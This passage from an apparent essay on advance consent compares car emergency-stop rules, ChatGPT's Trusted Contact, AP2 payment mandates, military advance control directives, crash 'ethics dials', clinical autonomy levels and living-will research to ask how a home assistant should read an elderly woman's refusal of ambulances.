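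Stopping in a live lane can cause a crash, so car makers have wanted the car to steer somewhere safer. A proposal from two industry bodies, UNECE's *UN R79* (2019), described a function that would warn an incapacitated driver, and possibly revive them, while changing lanes to reach a place such as the hard shoulder. A later draft, UNECE's *Description of Risk Mitigation Function (RMF)*, defined it as a function that may steer for a limited time to reach a safe stop when the driver becomes unresponsive.

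During the negotiations, according to UNECE's *UN R79* (2021), the British delegate said it was unclear how reliably such systems would communicate with the driver, and the German delegate asked about pedestrians and whether to allow lane changes on every type of road. The manufacturers' representative replied that he knew of no crash that these systems had caused. Cars with such functions were already on the road, and without the rule, new ones would soon have been impossible to approve. In June 2021 the countries adopted the rule by seven votes to none, with 27 abstentions.

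France has since proposed, in UNECE's *UN R79* (2025), that manufacturers supply an objective way to determine when the function starts. Without one, an inspector cannot easily check whether the warnings came before or after the car took over.

### Trusted Contact

In May 2026, OpenAI began to offer a form of advance consent in ChatGPT. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name someone the company may alert if the user appears to be at serious risk of self-harm.

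The user chooses one adult in the settings. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and must accept it within a week, or the feature stays off. The user therefore consents to a limited disclosure, and the contact consents to receiving it.

Afterwards, automated systems monitor the user's conversations. If they detect talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to reach out first, and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of trained people then reviews the situation, aiming to finish within an hour. If the reviewers agree that the concern is serious, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, text or app. The message gives only the general reason, asks the contact to check in, and includes no extracts from the chat.

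OpenAI's help page *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* adds that no person reviews the conversation or contacts the friend unless the user has first received the warning. The sample message says that the system may have misread the conversation and that the contact is not responsible for keeping the user safe. OpenAI also says that the feature is not an emergency service. An hour may be quick enough for a friend to ring someone in despair, but it would be far too slow for a cardiac arrest.

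The user can remove the contact at any time, and contacts can remove themselves. This makes the feature the reverse of a Ulysses contract, because someone who set it up on a good day can undo it on their worst, perhaps just after the warning appears. OpenAI does not explain whether the alert is still sent if the user removes the contact while the reviewers are at work. Cancelling it would put the user's latest choice ahead of the one they made with a clearer head.

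There is little evidence so far on how well the feature works. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson told the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee that the feature had seen "good adoption" but gave no figures. OpenAI does not seem to have published how many alerts it has sent or how many were mistaken. NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT.

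Chatterjee, her editor and several other users had never seen the feature mentioned. A colleague who signed up for the first time was not told about it either. When she asked the voice version about it, it answered that she might be thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work by voice. ChatGPT may suggest setting it up when a typed conversation shows signs of suicidal distress, but the user then has to decide during the crisis. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, thought it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users before any emergency.

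Other specialists disagreed about whom it would reach. In focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside, people who had suicidal thoughts or had survived attempts wanted to be able to choose a contact in advance, while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden, and doubted that a chatbot could help them overcome that belief. Allison (2026), in *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature can alert a trusted contact*, worried that those most at risk would learn to word their messages so that the system doesn't detect them. This is a reporter's guess, but it is plausible because the warning shows users which conversations trigger it. Users might also become less open with the chatbot.

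### Purchases while the buyer is away

A more exact format for advance consent comes from software that shops for people. This software has nothing to do with emergencies, but it too must act within limits that an absent person set earlier. *Agent Payments Protocol*, a guide by the payment company Worldline to Google's protocol of that name, gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to buy a pair of limited-edition sneakers the moment they go on sale next Tuesday, provided they cost less than €250.

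AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits this permission into two stages. The agent first turns the request into open mandates, digital documents that list the constraints on the purchase and the payment. The customer sees them on a trusted screen, which no language model may run, and approves them with a digital signature. When the sneakers go on sale, the agent fills in closed mandates for that purchase and signs them with its own key. The merchant and the company that supplies the payment details each receive the open and closed mandates relevant to them and check that the purchase fits the constraints.

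The protocol treats the agent as a potential attacker. All the checks must run in ordinary code that gives the same answer every time, even if the merchant uses a language model for other work. The open mandate names the agent's key, so another agent cannot use it. The closed mandate contains a hash, a short code computed from the merchant's signed offer that would change if the offer did. The agent may not present a mandate again unless it has received a rejection, so it cannot buy five pairs on one permission. Signed receipts let everyone reconstruct what the customer approved and what the agent bought.

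This comes close to the log that defenders of the literal reading wanted. It is just as rigid, since the agent will not buy the sneakers at €251, but that is tolerable for shoes. The agent can misunderstand the customer only at the first stage, when it turns a sentence into constraints, and the customer is still there to correct it. Ana's assistant did not show her how it had interpreted "never".

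The format is weaker on withdrawal. The main specification describes no step for revoking an open mandate and instead recommends that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows. Early expiry suits a purchase planned for Tuesday, but it would recreate XB's problem for a standing instruction, because the permission could lapse while the person was unable to renew it.

A signature that a merchant can verify must also have legal effect. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?*, argues that European law already provides for this through its rules on agency. The software is not a party to the contract, and the customer is bound only within the authority they gave, unless the agent reasonably appeared to the merchant to have wider authority. Under Europe's updated digital identity rules, a customer could carry an official electronic statement of that authority, such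 as permission to spend up to €100, though the system is being introduced gradually. If the agent goes beyond clear instructions, the customer's claim is against the company that supplied the agent. Working groups at FIDO, an industry alliance for authentication standards, are due to continue standardising AP2.

### How much each leaves to the machine

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who or what interprets it | How the person withdraws |
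|---|---|---|---|
| English advance decision | Loss of capacity and the specified treatment | Doctors, then a court | By any means while they have capacity, or by clearly inconsistent conduct |
| POLST | The medical condition on the form | Paramedics and doctors | By cancelling or replacing the form |
| Ulysses contract | Early signs the person listed | A psychiatrist | Only while well, where the law enforces it |
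| Implanted defibrillator | A dangerous heart rhythm | The device | Through a clinician |
| Car's emergency stop | No response to warnings | The car | By taking control or switching the system off |
| Trusted Contact | Talk of self-harm | Software, then trained people | By removing the contact |
| Payment mandate | An offer within the constraints | The agent, checked by ordinary code | By letting it expire |

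The defibrillator and the car can act entirely on their own because they don't have to interpret, and so can't misread, anything the person has said. The defibrillator measures a heart rhythm, the car detects a missing response, and their designers decided long before what each should do next. Both can still misjudge the situation. Payment mandates, by contrast, begin with a person's words, which the shopping agent interprets. The customer approves the result before it takes effect, and after that the checks only compare prices, dates and signatures.

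Trusted Contact leaves the most interpretation to software, since a sentence about wanting to disappear may be a joke, a song lyric or a plan. It is also the only one of the four machine systems in which people review the software's judgment before the system acts, and the action is mild.

Ana's assistant would have to do more than any of these systems. It must judge from a sensor reading whether she is in danger and decide whether an earlier statement covers that danger, without a reviewer to consult or an agreed list of constraints.

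## Proposals for recording consent for autonomous systems

Several proposals would give a machine like Ana's assistant the agreed list of constraints it lacks. In military ethics, *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) adapts the medical advance directive into an "advance control directive", a document in which a commander authorises beforehand what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene.

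Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, starts with the difficulty of supervising systems that run at a different speed from people. Some, such as automated defences against a cyberattack, react faster than a person can follow. Others, such as an underwater vehicle crossing an ocean at a few knots, do so little for so long that an operator's attention drifts. A swarm of robots makes more decisions at once than anyone can watch. Training can speed up practised reactions but not careful deliberation, so Devitt proposes that people deliberate before the machine sets out.

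The commander prepares the directive with lawyers, engineers, simulation experts, decision scientists and people with operational experience. They rehearse the mission in simulation, slowing fast systems and speeding up slow ones until a person can follow each decision. The commander who signs needs to know the system intimately. Devitt suggests that more senior commanders should understand the main decision points and limits, and accept ultimate responsibility for the deployment.

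The directive describes the machine, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out and their limits, the legal obligations that apply, and the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk. It separates the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's. It also covers safety procedures, the recovery of a damaged machine, and the records the machine must keep for later review. One of Devitt's less controversial examples is a set of rules for robots that search underground tunnels for miners. She argues that if a use of autonomous weapons is justified, it should have such a directive, but she does not argue for any particular use.

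On Devitt's account, a signature makes the commander responsible only under conditions much like those for consent to medical treatment. The commander must decide freely, know the relevant facts and be capable of the task. Showing the commander only the facts that favour deployment would undermine that responsibility. The law also requires an identifiable person who directs the machine and answers for its behaviour, including what it fails to do. Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel near a stranded boat should help the people aboard, even if that reveals the vessel's position. Planners have to consider such cases beforehand, because the commander will also be responsible if the vessel does nothing.

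Devitt herself raises the main objection, that medical directives have often failed to achieve what patients wanted. Decisions near the end of life change quickly with the patient's condition, and conversations beforehand rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. She replies that designers can limit a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that a machine will not change its mind or depart from what the commander authorised. The first point is sound, but the second doesn't help, because a machine that never departs from the plan makes the problem worse when events differ from it.

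The comparison with medicine is also weak because a patient who signs a directive accepts a risk to her own life, while a commander mostly accepts risks to other people. Devitt answers that commanders risk legal liability and moral injury, the lasting distress of having caused a wrong. These risks give commanders a reason to be careful, but their signature is still an authorisation, not consent, because the people the machine might harm have not agreed to anything.

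### A dial for unavoidable crashes

Self-driving cars raise the same difficulty, because a passenger's advance choice can decide whether a pedestrian lives. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a dial that the passenger sets before a crash in which any manoeuvre would kill someone. The car sacrifices its passenger to save others on the altruistic setting, saves its passenger at others' expense on the egoistic setting, and gives every life equal weight and minimises deaths on the impartial setting.

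The dial was proposed mainly for a legal reason. A human driver who stays on course and kills pedestrians to save her own life may escape punishment, because the law can excuse people who act out of necessity. A programmer who makes the same choice is in no danger, and it is disputed whether this defence covers people who aren't protecting themselves or their family. The dial gives the choice back to a person whose life is at stake.

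Deciding beforehand also removes an excuse that human drivers have. Suppose a car can stay on course and kill several pedestrians or swerve and kill one, with no risk to the people inside. A driver who stays on course can argue that letting people die is less bad than killing someone. Contissa and colleagues hold that nobody who decides beforehand can use this argument, because choosing in advance to stay on course is as deliberate as choosing to swerve. The dial therefore has no effect in this case, and the car should minimise deaths.

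In real traffic, a manoeuvre usually creates a risk of death, not a certainty, so Contissa and colleagues also describe a dial with continuous settings. The passenger gives her own life a weight between 0 and 1, and a pedestrian's life gets the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of that person's death and chooses the course with the smaller result.

| Weight on the passenger | Chance that swerving kills the passenger | Chance that staying on course kills the pedestrian | Weighted loss from swerving | Weighted loss from staying | Car's choice |
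|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerve |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.28 | Stay on course |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerve |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 | 0.05 | Stay on course |
| 0.99 | 2% | 100% | 0.0198 | 0.01 | Stay on course |

In the last row, the car kills a pedestrian for certain to spare its passenger a 2 percent risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the necessity defence would cover this, and they leave regulators or courts to limit how selfish a setting can be. A manufacturer whose dial allowed illegal settings would share the liability. Insurers should charge passengers more if they choose selfish settings.

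The defence may be doubtful even for moderate settings. Legal systems commonly require a present danger, and a passenger who turns the dial in her driveway is not yet in danger. Contissa and colleagues think the defence may still apply because her life is at stake in the crash and she anticipated this when she chose the setting. But surely a driver is excused partly because she had no time to think, and a passenger setting the dial has plenty of time.

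The argument that such choices belong to the user predates the dial. Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, describes a car that is about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child trips and falls in its path. It can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger, Steve. Millar argues that a device which settles a moral question acts as a proxy for whoever set it. A manufacturer that sets the car to protect Steve treats him paternalistically, even if he would have chosen the same setting. Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* compares this with medicine, where doctors may not impose their own answers to deeply personal questions on patients.

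The comparison with a patient who refuses treatment works only partly, because the patient usually puts only herself in danger. Millar gives the decision to Steve because Steve's life is at risk and the manufacturer's is not. That is a good reason to prefer Steve's choice to the manufacturer's, but the child's life is at risk too.

Gogoll and Müller, as summarised by Contissa and colleagues, argue that all cars should have one mandatory setting that minimises the risk of harm to people in traffic. They say this is in each passenger's own interest, because letting people choose their own settings would probably lead to a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off.

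For example, suppose that in 1,000 crashes a year, a car can save either its one passenger or two pedestrians, and that everyone is equally likely to be a passenger or a pedestrian. If every car is impartial, 1,000 people die. If every car protects its passenger, 2,000 die, so everyone's risk doubles. But each person is still safer choosing the protective setting, whatever others choose, because their own car's setting affects their safety only when they are inside it. Requiring all cars to be impartial prevents this. Consent provides a separate reason for such a rule, because a passenger can accept a risk only for herself, not for pedestrians.

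Critics of a mandatory setting argue that it could lead to more deaths by putting people off driverless cars that are safer than human drivers. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports online surveys in the UK and Japan that found striking differences between the two countries. Most UK respondents wanted to buy cars that prioritise either saving the most lives or protecting their own family. In surveys from 2015 that Contissa and colleagues cite, people approved of cars that minimise deaths but preferred to ride in ones that protect their passengers. These answers concern imaginary purchases, so they are weak evidence of how many people would refuse to buy. *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues against any ethics settings, whether personal or mandatory.

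The objection about other people matters less for Ana, whose instruction mainly puts her own life at risk. It would matter more if she lived in a block of flats and told the assistant never to call the fire brigade.

### Conditions for valid consent

Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, says that ideally everyone whom an agent's action might harm should consent to it. In his example, software that posts a group photograph for a user also needs permission from the friends in the picture. He criticises the usual practice of "notice and choice", in which a company discloses what it will do with people's data and asks them to agree. People click to agree because they cannot negotiate the terms, and they have little idea how others will later combine and share the information.

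Singh proposes a fuller set of conditions, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's distinction between objective, subjective and practical standards for judging what people communicate. The conditions concern people who give permission, but they are also useful for testing Ana's refusal.

| Standard | Condition | Ana's sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Others can observe the consent | Met, since she spoke aloud |
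| Objective | Nobody coerces the person | Met |
| Subjective | The person is mentally fit to decide | Probably met |
| Subjective | The person believes and intends that they are consenting | Met for false alarms, doubtful for a collapse |
| Subjective | The person is paying attention | Doubtful, since she was irritated |
| Subjective | The person's beliefs are true and complete | Doubtful, since she may not know how the assistant interprets "never" |
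| Practical | The consent meets legal requirements | Not if it has to bind an English doctor who is trying to save her life |
| Practical | The party receiving consent does not dominate the person | Probably met, though the manufacturer sets the terms |
| Practical | That party does not mislead the person | Depends on what the manufacturer told her |

If Ana's refusal fails some of these conditions, it is no longer decisive, but it does not become permission to call. The assistant still needs a separate ground for calling, such as presumed consent.

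Courts usually judge consent after something has gone wrong. Singh wants software to assess it beforehand as well, when deciding whether to act. He also repeats the philosopher Larry Alexander's distinction between wrongdoing, which is harming someone without their actual consent, and culpability, which is acting without believing they consented. On this account, if Ana privately meant to refuse every ambulance, an assistant that calls one for good reasons does wrong, but its makers may not be culpable.

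Singh requires a person's beliefs to be "true and complete", which he explains as meaning that the beliefs that bear on the consent are true and include the relevant facts. A person can meet this condition without knowing everything about a future emergency, but which facts are relevant will depend on the emergency. His paper sets out a research programme and has no tested method for checking the conditions. It says that software should ask for consent explicitly without becoming tedious, which is difficult if the software has to cover nine conditions.

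### When nobody approves the individual case

A person who gives valid consent must still decide how much the machine may do without asking again. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026) sorts clinical AI into five levels of autonomy. The comparisons with Ana's assistant in the table are only illustrations.

| Level | What the system does | Comparable act by Ana's assistant |
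|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Provides information | Reports her heart rate |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends a decision | Suggests that she see a doctor |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that a person must approve in that case | Calls an ambulance after she says yes |
| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts within set limits, with no approval for the individual case | Calls when she does not respond |
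| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages a situation and adapts as it goes | Changes its own rules on when to call |

Liu and Liu call the step from A2 to A3 the delegation boundary. Below it, a person considers the particular case and explicitly authorises the action before the system carries it out, while above it the system relies on a general permission given earlier. If Ana answers "yes, call" during the countdown her assistant might use, the assistant acts at A2. If it calls because she stays silent, it acts at A3, since an unconscious person's silence does not authorise the call.

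The scale classifies each task and action within a workflow, so the same device can be at A1 for medication and A3 for falls. For each task and action, a "scope of practice" records what the system may do and under what conditions. A safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough, links that authority to evidence from the setting where people use it. If the conditions are not met, the system withholds the action, drops to a lower level or stops. Liu and Liu do not treat a higher level as better, and think A1 or A2 may remain the right choice.

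The main reason to let a system act without human review is that people cannot review everything well. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) propose that a system should act alone on a defined subset of patients and support clinicians with the rest. They expect better overall results than from existing ways of combining people and AI, and perhaps less time spent on review. An obvious objection is that nobody would be there to notice the system's mistakes on the patients it handles alone.

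Recent policy proposals assign responsibility for such errors in advance. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft bill that Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy posted for comment on 24 November. The bill distinguishes assistive systems from "directive" ones, which follow an approved written protocol and carry out a clinical action before a provider reviews it. A third class diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The company behind a system would have the same responsibility as a healthcare provider and no protection from malpractice claims. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* summarises the association's non-binding framework of 13 October, which assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability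 to prevent harm.

Liu and Liu want independent tests of whether different people would assign a system the same level, and whether the proposed controls are practical and affect patients' care. Even a reliable scale would not establish whether a patient had consented. A clinician's approval of an action does not mean the patient has agreed to it, and a patient may agree to an action without agreeing to let a machine decide when to take it.

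### Ana's sentence as a record

In *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto offers a model for recording such a permission. A responsible person writes a mandate that contains a goal in ordinary language, fixed rules that software can check exactly, guidance for borderline cases, an expiry date and the name of someone who takes over when a case falls outside the mandate. The person can revoke the mandate, but the machine can't create, change or revoke it. Haryanto designed it for work such as finance and clinical triage, and presents it as a concept that still needs to be built and tested.

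Suppose that after the second false alarm, Ana's assistant had responded to her complaint by drafting the following record, and she had read it on a screen and approved it.

| Part of the record | Ana's entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The assistant detects that Ana may have fallen or become ill |
| Permitted acts | Ask her aloud, twice within thirty seconds, whether she needs help. If she does not answer, call an ambulance, tell the dispatcher about this record and ring the neighbour |
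| Refused acts | Calling an ambulance when Ana has said she does not want one |
| Purpose | To avoid needless callouts, and to get help when Ana cannot ask for it |
| Unlisted cases | Ring the neighbour and do as she decides. If she does not answer within two minutes and Ana's life may be in danger, call an ambulance |
| Person to contact | The neighbour who has a key and has agreed to this role |
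| Expiry | One year after approval, with a reminder a month before. If Ana cannot respond on that date, the record stays in force until she can |
| Withdrawal | Ana tells the assistant, which repeats the change back to her and asks her to confirm it |

The record handles a false alarm well when Ana can hear the assistant. Suppose she lies down on the kitchen floor to reach something under the fridge, and the assistant detects a possible fall. It asks whether she needs help, she says she's fine, and it calls nobody. If she is wearing headphones, she doesn't hear it ask either time, and an ambulance comes. The assistant has followed every rule in the record and still caused the needless callout that Ana wanted to avoid. This happens because she and the assistant's makers decided in advance that it should treat silence as a sign that she cannot answer.

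Ana might then lose patience and repeat her earlier statement, "Never call an ambulance for me again." The record lets her withdraw permission by speaking, so the assistant has to work out whether she is withdrawing it or just complaining. This time she is awake and present, so it can ask her, and it should ask specifically whether she wants no ambulance even when she can't answer.

If Ana keeps the record, a collapse is much simpler to handle than it was under her original sentence. The assistant finds her on the floor, asks twice, gets no answer and calls an ambulance after thirty seconds. It doesn't need to estimate what she meant by "never", because she has decided what should happen when she doesn't respond. It acts at level A3, on her advance consent. The delay could still harm her if her heart has stopped, and she may not have considered that when she approved it. The assistant also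 has to recognise that the person on the floor is Ana and not her sister, whom the record doesn't mention.

Suppose that Ana has a stroke. She is awake on the floor with one side of her face drooping, and she answers "no" to every question, including whether her name is Ana. Nobody foresaw this when drafting the record, but it looks like a listed case because she has apparently refused an ambulance, which fits the entry for refused acts. An assistant that takes the entry literally will leave her where she is. Her purpose supports calling an ambulance, because she wanted help when she could not ask for it. To use the rule for unlisted cases, the assistant must first judge that her "no" is a symptom and not a decision.

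Haryanto's design would make that hard. It checks the fixed rules first, and then a language model compares the proposed action with the guidance and the stated goal. The second check can block an action that the rules allow or refer it to a person, but it cannot permit one that the rules forbid. If the refusal is recorded as a fixed rule, the assistant will not call an ambulance, even when the call would clearly serve Ana's purpose. This order makes sense for software that spends a company's money, because a blocked payment can usually wait. In an emergency, both this order and Liu and Liu's rule that a system may withhold an action when its supporting conditions fail are dangerous, unless the designers also treat a withheld ambulance call as a possible harm.

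The designers could instead have the assistant ring the neighbour whenever a refusal seems to conflict with the record's purpose. She might speak to Ana through the assistant, hear that Ana's answers make no sense and tell it to call for help. But the assistant has to notice the conflict first. If the neighbour doesn't pick up within two minutes, it also has to decide whether Ana's life may be in danger.

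## Whether better drafting can settle the question in advance

Ana could add an entry to her record for a stroke that makes her answer "no" to everything, and another for evenings when she is wearing headphones. If she and the designers could continue until the record covered every case, the literal and intended readings would no longer differ, and a machine could follow her words literally without leaving her on the floor by mistake. People who hold the other two views could still object, because Ana might change her mind after approving the record, or might have chosen badly.

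### Why contracts have gaps

In economics, a complete contingent contract is an agreement that settles what should happen in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that people routinely cannot write one, and that designers face the same difficulty when they specify goals for AI systems. One of their examples is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Neither side intends this seemingly complete promise to make the seller deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or to make the buyer pay for rotten peas.

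Some gaps exist because nobody thought of the case, and others because writing instructions for every rare event takes more effort than it seems worth. More drafting will not help when an instruction depends on a fact that nobody can check. A court cannot enforce a term about something it cannot verify, and Ana's assistant cannot apply an entry that begins "if her refusal is a symptom" unless it can tell whether the refusal is one. People also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate when they know more, but Ana cannot renegotiate while she is unconscious.

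Contracts work despite their gaps because law and custom fill many of them. A worker hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in her path, even though her contract does not mention vases, because both sides understood from the start that she should not break things. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase. English law sets aside an advance refusal if unforeseen circumstances would have changed the person's decision. That rule is an implied term of the same kind, which Parliament put into statute.

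Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do not think designers can solve the problem by programming in a community's norms, because these depend too much on context. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody will mind if the vase breaks. But the patients may mind a great deal if the vase is sacred and they believe that breaking it will slow their recovery. They therefore propose research on machines that can work out which norms apply, as people do. But such a machine would be interpreting Ana's record, and the extra drafting was supposed to make interpretation unnecessary.

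If gaps are unavoidable, someone needs the authority to decide the cases that fall into them. A well-known result in economics is that two parties do best together when control of an asset goes to the one whose decisions outside their contract affect its value more. Ana's record lets her neighbour decide unlisted cases, and the neighbour can find out things about the collapse that Ana could not have known when she approved the record.

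Precise terms can even make things worse. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may put less effort into creative teaching, which is harder to measure, so a fixed salary may work better. The maker of Ana's assistant can count needless callouts fairly easily, but it may never hear about an emergency the device missed. A strict limit on callouts could therefore lead designers to build an assistant that misses more emergencies.

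This theory does not show how often gaps matter in practice. Someone buying sneakers through a shopping agent can specify nearly everything important. Medicine provides evidence on harder cases, because many people have written instructions for a time when they cannot speak. ACEP Now (2014) put the number of advance directives in the United States at 90 million.

### Five conditions for a living will

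A living will is an advance directive that states which treatments a person would want or refuse. Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) argue in *Enough* that the American policy of encouraging everyone to write one has failed. They list five conditions that must all hold for the policy to work and present evidence against each.

| Condition | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People have a living will | About 18% of Americans had one. In a group of dialysis patients, all thought it a good idea and 35% had one |
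| They know what they will want | Of 201 older people, 12% chose a treatment when researchers described it negatively and 30% when they described it positively |
| They can state it | When Schneider asked people what their living wills said, the usual answer was "It says I don't want to be a vegetable" |
| The document reaches whoever decides | Of 182 hospital patients who had completed one, 26% had charts that recorded it accurately |
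| Readers understand and follow it | Relatives predicted about 70% of patients' choices correctly, whether or not they could consult the document |

Because every condition must hold, small chances of failure add up. If each of the five conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold only about a third of the time.

A home assistant could help with some of these conditions. It can prompt Ana to record her wishes and keep the document accessible. Fagerlin and Schneider consider getting the document to the right people the easiest of the five conditions to meet, though too expensive to meet in hospitals. But storing Ana's answer perfectly does not help her predict what she will want.

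Earlier attempts to improve living wills are discouraging. The first ones were too general to give doctors much guidance. Drafters then wrote detailed questionnaires, which asked more than most patients could understand. Later they tried the "values history", in which patients describe their broad beliefs so that others can infer answers to particular questions. Fagerlin and Schneider expect these descriptions to be too vague to decide a real case.

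One of their findings is more encouraging for emergencies. Living wills did not help relatives or primary care doctors predict what patients wanted, but emergency doctors who had never met the patient predicted better with the document than without it. A newly installed assistant knows as little about Ana as those doctors knew about their patients, so a written record might help it too. Fagerlin and Schneider also accept that a living will may suit a patient with a plain condition, an imminent crisis and strong, specific wishes. Ben fits that description much better than Ana.

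Evidence on whether patients get what they asked for is mixed. In one study that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, a quarter of patients received care inconsistent with their living wills. *Translation of patients’ advance directives in intensive care units* summarises a more favourable study, in which 83 percent of those who wanted limited care and 97 percent of those who wanted comfort care received it. However, some of these patients might have received the same care without an advance directive.

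### Whether wishes last

Even a perfectly clear record can be out of date. An analysis of eleven studies, cited by Fagerlin and Schneider, found that 71 percent of preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same over periods as short as two years. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 newer studies with 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. Among the 15 studies of good quality, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each additional round of questions.

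These figures probably overstate how often people truly change their minds. The review counted any single change, and used the highest figure when a study gave several. Asking more often also gives people more chances to change an answer by mistake or in a passing mood. But a passing mood is still a problem if the person recorded their standing instruction that day.

Murali and colleagues found no difference in stability between broad goals and opinions about particular treatments, so recording goals instead may not make a record last longer. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* suggests that stability depends on the goal. Researchers asked frail older people up to three times in 24 weeks how important six aims were to them. At least 80 percent gave stable answers about each of five aims, such as being comfortable or staying independent, but only 61 percent did so about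 extending life. Each figure comes from only 54 to 63 people, but extending life, the least stable aim, is the one that matters most when someone has collapsed.

An assistant cannot correct for such changes by assuming that people gradually come to want more treatment or less. In *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer*, 68 percent of patients kept the same preference throughout, and the others changed in no consistent direction. The evidence comes mostly from people who were already seriously ill, so it applies more directly to Ben than to Ana.

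People sometimes state a wish more firmly than they hold it. *Advance Care Planning (ACP) vs. Advance Serious Illness Preparations and Planning (ASIPP)* describes a fit older woman who declared, "I would never want to be on machines." When her visitor asked whether she would accept them temporarily if she could recover fully, her determined look changed to something close to panic. She had spoken as categorically as Ana, but a single follow-up question raised doubt about what she meant.

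### When readers misunderstand the document

The standard American living will takes effect only if the patient is terminally ill or in a persistent vegetative state. It can be legally valid long before then, as the emergency physician Ferdinando Mirarchi explains in EP Monthly's *Living Wills Versus the Will to Live*. Clinicians often confuse it with a do-not-resuscitate (DNR) order, which applies whenever the patient's heart stops. American Medical News' *Clearing up confusion on advance directives* (2012) reports that Mirarchi found staff standing frozen around a man in cardiac arrest because the man had a living will. Mirarchi shocked the man's heart, and the man survived.

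Mirarchi leads a series of studies called The Realistic Interpretation of Advance Directives (TRIAD). In *TRIAD II*, Mirarchi, Kalantzis and colleagues (2009) surveyed 127 paramedics and emergency medical technicians at a training event. After reading a living will, 90 percent classified the patient as DNR (do not resuscitate). Respondents then said what they would do in three emergencies, first with the living will alone and then with one that also stated "full code", an instruction to attempt resuscitation.

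| Emergency and treatment | Would treat, living will alone | Would treat, "full code" added |
|---|---|---|
| Case A, breathing tube | 15% | 56% |
| Case B, shock to the heart | 40% | 59% |
| Case C, shock to the heart | 36% | 65% |

Adding two words to the document made a large difference, which is good evidence that careful drafting helps. But between 35 and 44 percent still would not have given the treatment, even though the document now included an instruction to resuscitate.

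In *TRIAD III*, as summarised by American Medical News, 78 percent of 768 doctors, who were residents and faculty at training institutions in 34 states, misread living wills as DNR orders. *TRIAD VIII* (Mirarchi, Cooney and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 1,366 doctors to one of two versions of an online survey about nine scenarios involving living wills or POLST forms, and 54 percent responded. With the documents alone, doctors reached consensus on resuscitation in two scenarios. When they also received a video message from the patient, they reached it in four. Mirarchi has an interest in this result because, according to a press release on Newswire, he founded a product for recording such videos.

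All these studies used imagined cases, so they do not show how often patients die because someone misread a document. Their results also depend on the researchers' view of the right answer. The American Association for Physician Leadership describes another TRIAD case, in which an otherwise healthy 46-year-old woman's heart stops after a heart attack. Her living will refuses all potentially lifesaving treatment. Of more than 700 doctors, 43 percent said they would intervene, and Mirarchi thinks the others were wrong because she was not terminally ill. If the document limited her refusal to terminal illness, they misread it. If that limit came only from law or medical custom, they read her words correctly but missed an implied term, and a machine that reads literally would miss it too.

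Even when an instruction states the condition under which it applies, someone has to judge whether that condition is met. Nursing home staff in Florida found 92-year-old Madeline Neumann unresponsive but breathing. In her living will, she had refused resuscitation if she was in the process of dying, so the staff had to decide whether she was. They called paramedics, who revived her, and she died in hospital a few days later. Her family sued, and a jury found against the home but not against its medical director.

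### Naming a person instead of listing treatments

Advance care planning is the wider process in which people discuss their values, choose someone to decide for them and record their wishes. In *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021) argue that it does not improve care at the end of life. They cite reviews of hundreds of studies, as well as five later trials with about 15,000 participants in total. The trials found no meaningful differences in patients' quality of life, in their use of health care or in whether their care matched their goals.

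The three doctors warn that a document can also discourage people from asking. In overwhelmed hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic, staff sometimes based treatment decisions on documents instead of talking to patients or their representatives. An assistant could make a similar mistake if it found Ana awake and consulted her record without speaking to her. Morrison and colleagues want people to name a trusted decision-maker in advance, and want researchers to work on the conversations people have when a real decision has to be made.

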